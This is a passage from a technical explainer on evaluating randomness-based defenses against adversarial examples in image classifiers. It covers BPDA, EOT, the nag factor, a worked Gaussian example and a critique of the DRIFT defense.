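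The table gives the accuracy after the attacks. For CIFAR-10 (small images) and MNIST (handwritten digits), it is a share of the entire test set.

| Defense | Images | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0% |
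| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 15% |

The first seven rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. The rows don't rank the defenses, because the images and perturbation budgets differ. The list also includes local intrinsic dimensionality, although its inventors proposed it as a way to study and detect adversarial examples, not as a defense.

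Averaging over random draws also worked against stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off some of the values inside the network. Ten draws per step were enough. The paper that introduced the defense had tested it with a single gradient step.

Several of the other defenses contain a step without a usable derivative, where averaging alone doesn't help. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. For such defenses, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defense normally to get the network's output, but computes the gradient as if a similar, smooth function had replaced that step. If the step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as if it left the image unchanged.

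Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was the exception. The attacks left it with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with its inventors' claims. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it obfuscated gradients. They also noted that other researchers had found it difficult to apply at the scale of ImageNet.

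## How to test a defense that relies on randomness

The mistakes made in evaluating random resizing and padding are easy to repeat with any random defense. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compiled a checklist for testing all kinds of defenses in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and warned that a useless defense could still pass every item. For random defenses, their advice and later results can be combined into five checks, which are best done in order.

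### 1. Fix what the attacker knows and how often they may try

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a random draw secret, like an encryption key, if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A fresh draw for every image meets both conditions, as long as the test assumes that the attacker knows the distribution. Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

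Fresh draws have a cost, though, because the attacker can submit the same image again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the nag factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the classifier labels an adversarial image correctly with probability p in each draw, it is right in all of N independent tries with probability

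$$p^N, \qquad \text{for example } 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If the classifier gets an image right in nine random draws out of ten, an attacker who can submit the image ten times and needs only one error succeeds about 65% of the time. If the defender had picked one draw at random and kept it, the attacker would succeed only 10% of the time, because every try would give the same answer.

Voting over several random draws reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. Even with 100 copies per vote, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below that of a version with fixed noise as the attacker made more tries.

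Anyone testing such a defense therefore has to state how many wrong draws count as a failure. Athalye and colleagues required the network to be wrong in all ten draws, which was the right rule for showing how thorough their attack was. For a system that accepts unlimited uploads, at least one error in ten draws should count as a failure. The image with p = 0.9 fails 65% of the time if one error is enough, and once in ten billion times if all ten draws must be wrong.

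Randomness can still slow down an attacker who sees only the network's answers and has a limited number of queries. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the network's raw scores, or logits, by a new random factor for each query, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. The top label never changes, but the confidence varies, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image has helped. They tested this defense with the Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that seem to work. The attack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on every image, after about 115 queries on average. The attacker then used EOT, averaging the answers to several identical queries at each step. The table gives the attack's success rate. The older defenses add random noise to the image, the network's internal values or its scores,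 and each range covers several settings.

| Queries averaged per step | Random logit scaling | Older noise defenses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36–40% | 57–59% |
| 10 | 43–55% | 70–83% |
| 25 | 62–76% | 85–97% |
| 100 | 72–74% | 84–85% |

Random logit scaling makes the attack more expensive, but the attack still succeeds on most images once the attacker averages enough. Dashtbani and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does little against attacks that use only the label. And averaging may not be the best way to attack it. All the scores share one random factor m, so an attacker who sees them can divide one gap by another:

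$$\frac{m z_y - m z_k}{m z_y - m z_j} = \frac{z_y - z_k}{z_y - z_j}$$

The factor cancels after a single query. The ratio reaches zero when the model scores label k as high as the true label y, so an attacker could try to lower it. The paper doesn't test this attack.

### 2. Fix the draw, then restore the randomness

When an attack on a randomized defense fails, the defense may be good or the attack may have a bug. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to make one random draw and use it for both the attack and the defense. If the attack still fails, it probably needs fixing. Once it works, testers can bring back the randomness a little at a time and check that the success rate starts to fall.

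Xie and colleagues' C&W attack would have passed the first part of this check, since it nearly always worked on the pattern it was optimized against. It then failed under random patterns, which they took as evidence that the defense worked. But an attack that works on one pattern and fails on others may only need to be optimized against more patterns.

Lucas and colleagues gradually restored randomness to DiffPure, a defense that adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. Under a PGD attack, DiffPure had 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise every time. Alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83%, and three gave the full 88%. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from the denoising, which isn't random. A defender can't count on keeping three patterns secret, and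 an attacker who knows them can compute the average gradient over all three exactly. A tester should run that attack before crediting randomness with the 21-point gain from one pattern to three.

### 3. Redraw at every step, and vary both steps and draws

The next attack to run is EOT, with new draws at every step. The tester has to choose how many steps to take and how many draws to average in each. Gao and colleagues compare attacks by the total number of gradient computations, which is the number of steps times the number of draws per step. They attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Ten steps with five draws each and 50 steps with one draw each both take 50 computations, and both fooled the classifier on all 1,000 test images.

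The best split between attack steps and random draws varies between defenses. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. It makes sense to run the same check on the number of draws, and to try several step sizes.

Ordinary EOT can be too weak, however, as the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) shows. Edward Raff and colleagues proposed this defense in 2019. It applies randomly selected changes, such as blurs, noise, color shifts and JPEG compression, to each image in random order. They reported that its accuracy under attack was 24 times that of earlier defenses, and it took three years for anyone to break it.

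In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Chawin Sitawarin, Zachary Golan-Strieb and David Wagner rebuilt BaRT for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, so the original evaluation used BPDA, training small neural networks to imitate the transformations. That attack reduced the rebuilt defense's accuracy to 52.3%. An attack that used exact gradients wherever they existed, and BPDA only for the remaining transformations, reduced it to 25.2%.

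The networks imitated the transformations poorly. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves pixels much farther. The attack worked better when it left the transformations out of the gradient calculation, reducing accuracy to 36.5%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this type that they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings. Its accuracy was 89.0% on clean images, 70.8% under ordinary EOT, and 6.3% under their own attack. Both attacks used exact gradients and fresh random draws, so the difference came from how each attack combined the gradients.

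Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient almost vanishes on draws where the network gives the true label a probability near 1, which are the draws the attacker most needs to change. The new attack averages the raw scores over the draws first, then raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong label relative to the true label's. It also gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections, which varies less between draws. It uses momentum as well, so each step also follows a running average of earlier gradients. The attack reduced accuracy to 51% with the new loss and gradient weighting but no momentum, and to 23% with momentum alone.

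AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, left accuracy at 85.5% even when it averaged ten random draws per step. It usually stops working on an image after the first misclassification, but against a random defense that misclassification may just be a lucky draw. The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its results leveled off, so a tester who stopped at the 40 or 100 steps common for ordinary networks would have overrated the defense.

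### 4. Ask where the measured robustness comes from

If a classifier keeps some accuracy under a good attack, the tester should find out whether the randomness is responsible. Gao and colleagues work through a small example in which a random defense makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. The example also shows how much the result depends on the way robustness is measured. Each label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The classifier outputs the sign of x, and the attacker may change x by up to 1.

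Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The classifier is right with probability Φ(1), or 84.1%. It stays right under attack only if x is more than 1 away from zero on the correct side, which has probability Φ(0), or 50%. Robust accuracy among correctly classified inputs is therefore

$$\frac{\Phi(0)}{\Phi(1)} = \frac{0.500}{0.841} = 59.4\%$$

Now the defense adds random noise with mean 1 and variance 1 to x before classifying it. The noisy input has variance 2, and its mean is 0 for one label and 2 for the other. The classifier is right 50% of the time for the first label and 92.1% of the time for the second, or 71.1% on average. Under attack the two figures fall to 24.0% and 76.0%, which again average 50%:

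$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(-1/\sqrt{2}) + \Phi(1/\sqrt{2})\right]}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi(0) + \Phi(\sqrt{2})\right]} = \frac{0.500}{0.711} = 70.4\%$$

The defender can recover some accuracy by retraining on noisy inputs, which moves the decision boundary from 0 to 1. A majority vote over many draws recovers the rest, because the noise averages out and the vote agrees with the sign of x.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct and robust, of all inputs | Robust, of correct inputs |
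|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
| With random noise | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| With noise, after retraining | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| With noise, retraining and majority vote | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

The rise in measured robustness from 59.4% to 70.4% comes entirely from a smaller denominator, which is the number of inputs the classifier gets right without an attack. The share of all inputs it gets right under attack stays at 50%. On balance, the defense only adds errors on inputs that the attacker could have broken anyway, and those inputs then drop out of the calculation. Hiding the random draw from the attacker doesn't contribute to the rise, because the attacker's best move is the same for every draw. Gao and colleagues instead treat the rise as robustness gained in exchange for accuracy (their supplement misprints the 70.4% as 67.7% in one place).

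The share of correct answers under attack stays at exactly 50% only because the attacker's budget is 1. With a budget of 0.5, the retrained defense lowers the share from 69.1% to 63.8%. With a budget of 1.5, the defense raises it from 30.9% to 36.2%, because the attack makes most of the undefended classifier's answers wrong and added noise makes them right more often. Even so, a tester should always report accuracy over all inputs alongside clean accuracy.

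Gao and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a random defense adds less robustness as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the randomness. They also found that robustness fell in image classifiers retrained on transformed images. One selling point of random resizing and padding was that Inception-v3 needed no retraining. It needed none because it hardly reacted to the random layers, which also meant that they could add little robustness.

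A direct test is to fix the random seed and attack again. Lucas and colleagues did this with randomized smoothing and found that the fixed and random versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. They got nearly identical results for a defense that adds noise and then moves the image toward more typical ones.

Randomized smoothing comes with mathematical guarantees, called certificates, but they don't show that hiding a random draw stops an attacker. If one label wins the vote over noisy copies of an image by a large enough margin, it is possible to prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the winner. This guarantee applies to the vote over the whole noise distribution, which is a fixed property of the image, so it holds even if the attacker knows that distribution perfectly. The defender samples random noise only to estimate the vote, because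 computing it exactly is impractical. Carlini and colleagues add that certificates cover only the particular inputs that someone has checked.

### 5. Do not rely on transfer alone

Testers should also build adversarial examples on a similar undefended network and try them on the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because transferred examples sometimes fool a defense that hides its gradients. But a defense that resists transferred examples may still fail against an attacker who targets it. Attacks that use no gradients have a similar limit, since those available in 2019 did poorly against randomized models in general.

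Transfer results also depend on details that have nothing to do with the defense. Xie and colleagues also used random resizing and padding in a transfer attack they published in 2019. The technique is now called input diversity, and many later transfer attacks include it by default. *The Scissors Effect*, from June 2026, reports that including it can make attacks less successful. The table gives average success against four ImageNet networks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

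| Network used to build the attack | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Input diversity adds 14.6 points for the standard network and subtracts 10.3 for the adversarially trained one. The likely reason is that resizing distorts the gradient in both networks but also removes noise, and adversarially trained networks have smoother gradients, with less noise to remove. The effect was much smaller on 32 × 32 images. Testing a defense with the stronger source network and input diversity on will overstate the defense's robustness. A tester can easily run the attack with and without input diversity and report the more successful attack.

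Researchers still use random resizing and padding as a benchmark for transfer attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes it among seven defenses and reports success rates against it from 8.0% to 50.1%, depending on the attack and the source network. This is a reasonable way to compare transfer attacks, but a reader who saw only the 8.0% might think the defense works. That figure is for the input diversity attack built on Inception-v3. The same attack built on a 101-layer ResNet scored 22.4%.

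### The checks applied to DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, September 2025) proposes a defense that targets the weakness EOT exploits. The defense puts four small filters in front of an image classifier and picks one at random for each pass. The filters are trained so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which should leave an attacker who averages them with little useful signal. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, the paper reports 54% to 64% accuracy across four networks under an attack that combines BPDA with EOT, including 60.2% for a ResNet.

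Those figures come from the weaker of the two adaptive attacks, which uses BPDA and so ignores the filters when computing the gradient, even though the filters have exact gradients. Plain EOT uses those gradients, and it left accuracy at 48% to 57%.

The paper assumes an attacker with full access to the defense, as it should, but doesn't test repeated attempts. These could matter a great deal because the defense chooses among only four filters. If the filters are equally likely and an adversarial image works against only one of them, it still has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

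Guesmi and Shafique also tested adversarial examples made on one filter against each of the others, and accuracy stayed between 42.5% and 77.3%. But they left out the results for examples made and tested on the same filter, so it is unclear whether the attack works even without randomness.

One of the four networks was tested with different numbers of draws per step. Its accuracy was 57.6% with five draws, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with twenty, so it was still falling at the largest number tested. The number of steps stayed at 40 throughout.

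The paper shows that DRIFT's robustness depends on the diverging gradients. Filters trained without that goal had less than 10% accuracy under adaptive attack. This fits the paper's explanation, but adversarial examples may also remain that the attack has trouble finding. The paper reports that DRIFT's gradients are accurate and neither vanish nor explode, which argues against some forms of obfuscation, though the gradients of random resizing and padding were also accurate for each pattern.

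DRIFT does well against the paper's attacks on the bare classifier and its attack that uses no gradients, but neither test can make up for a weak white-box attack. If the choice of filter is the only random element, as the paper describes, a stronger white-box attack could compute one gradient for each of the four filters instead of sampling them. This would give the exact average gradient at every step, with one gradient fewer than the attack behind the 60.2% result, whose five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.
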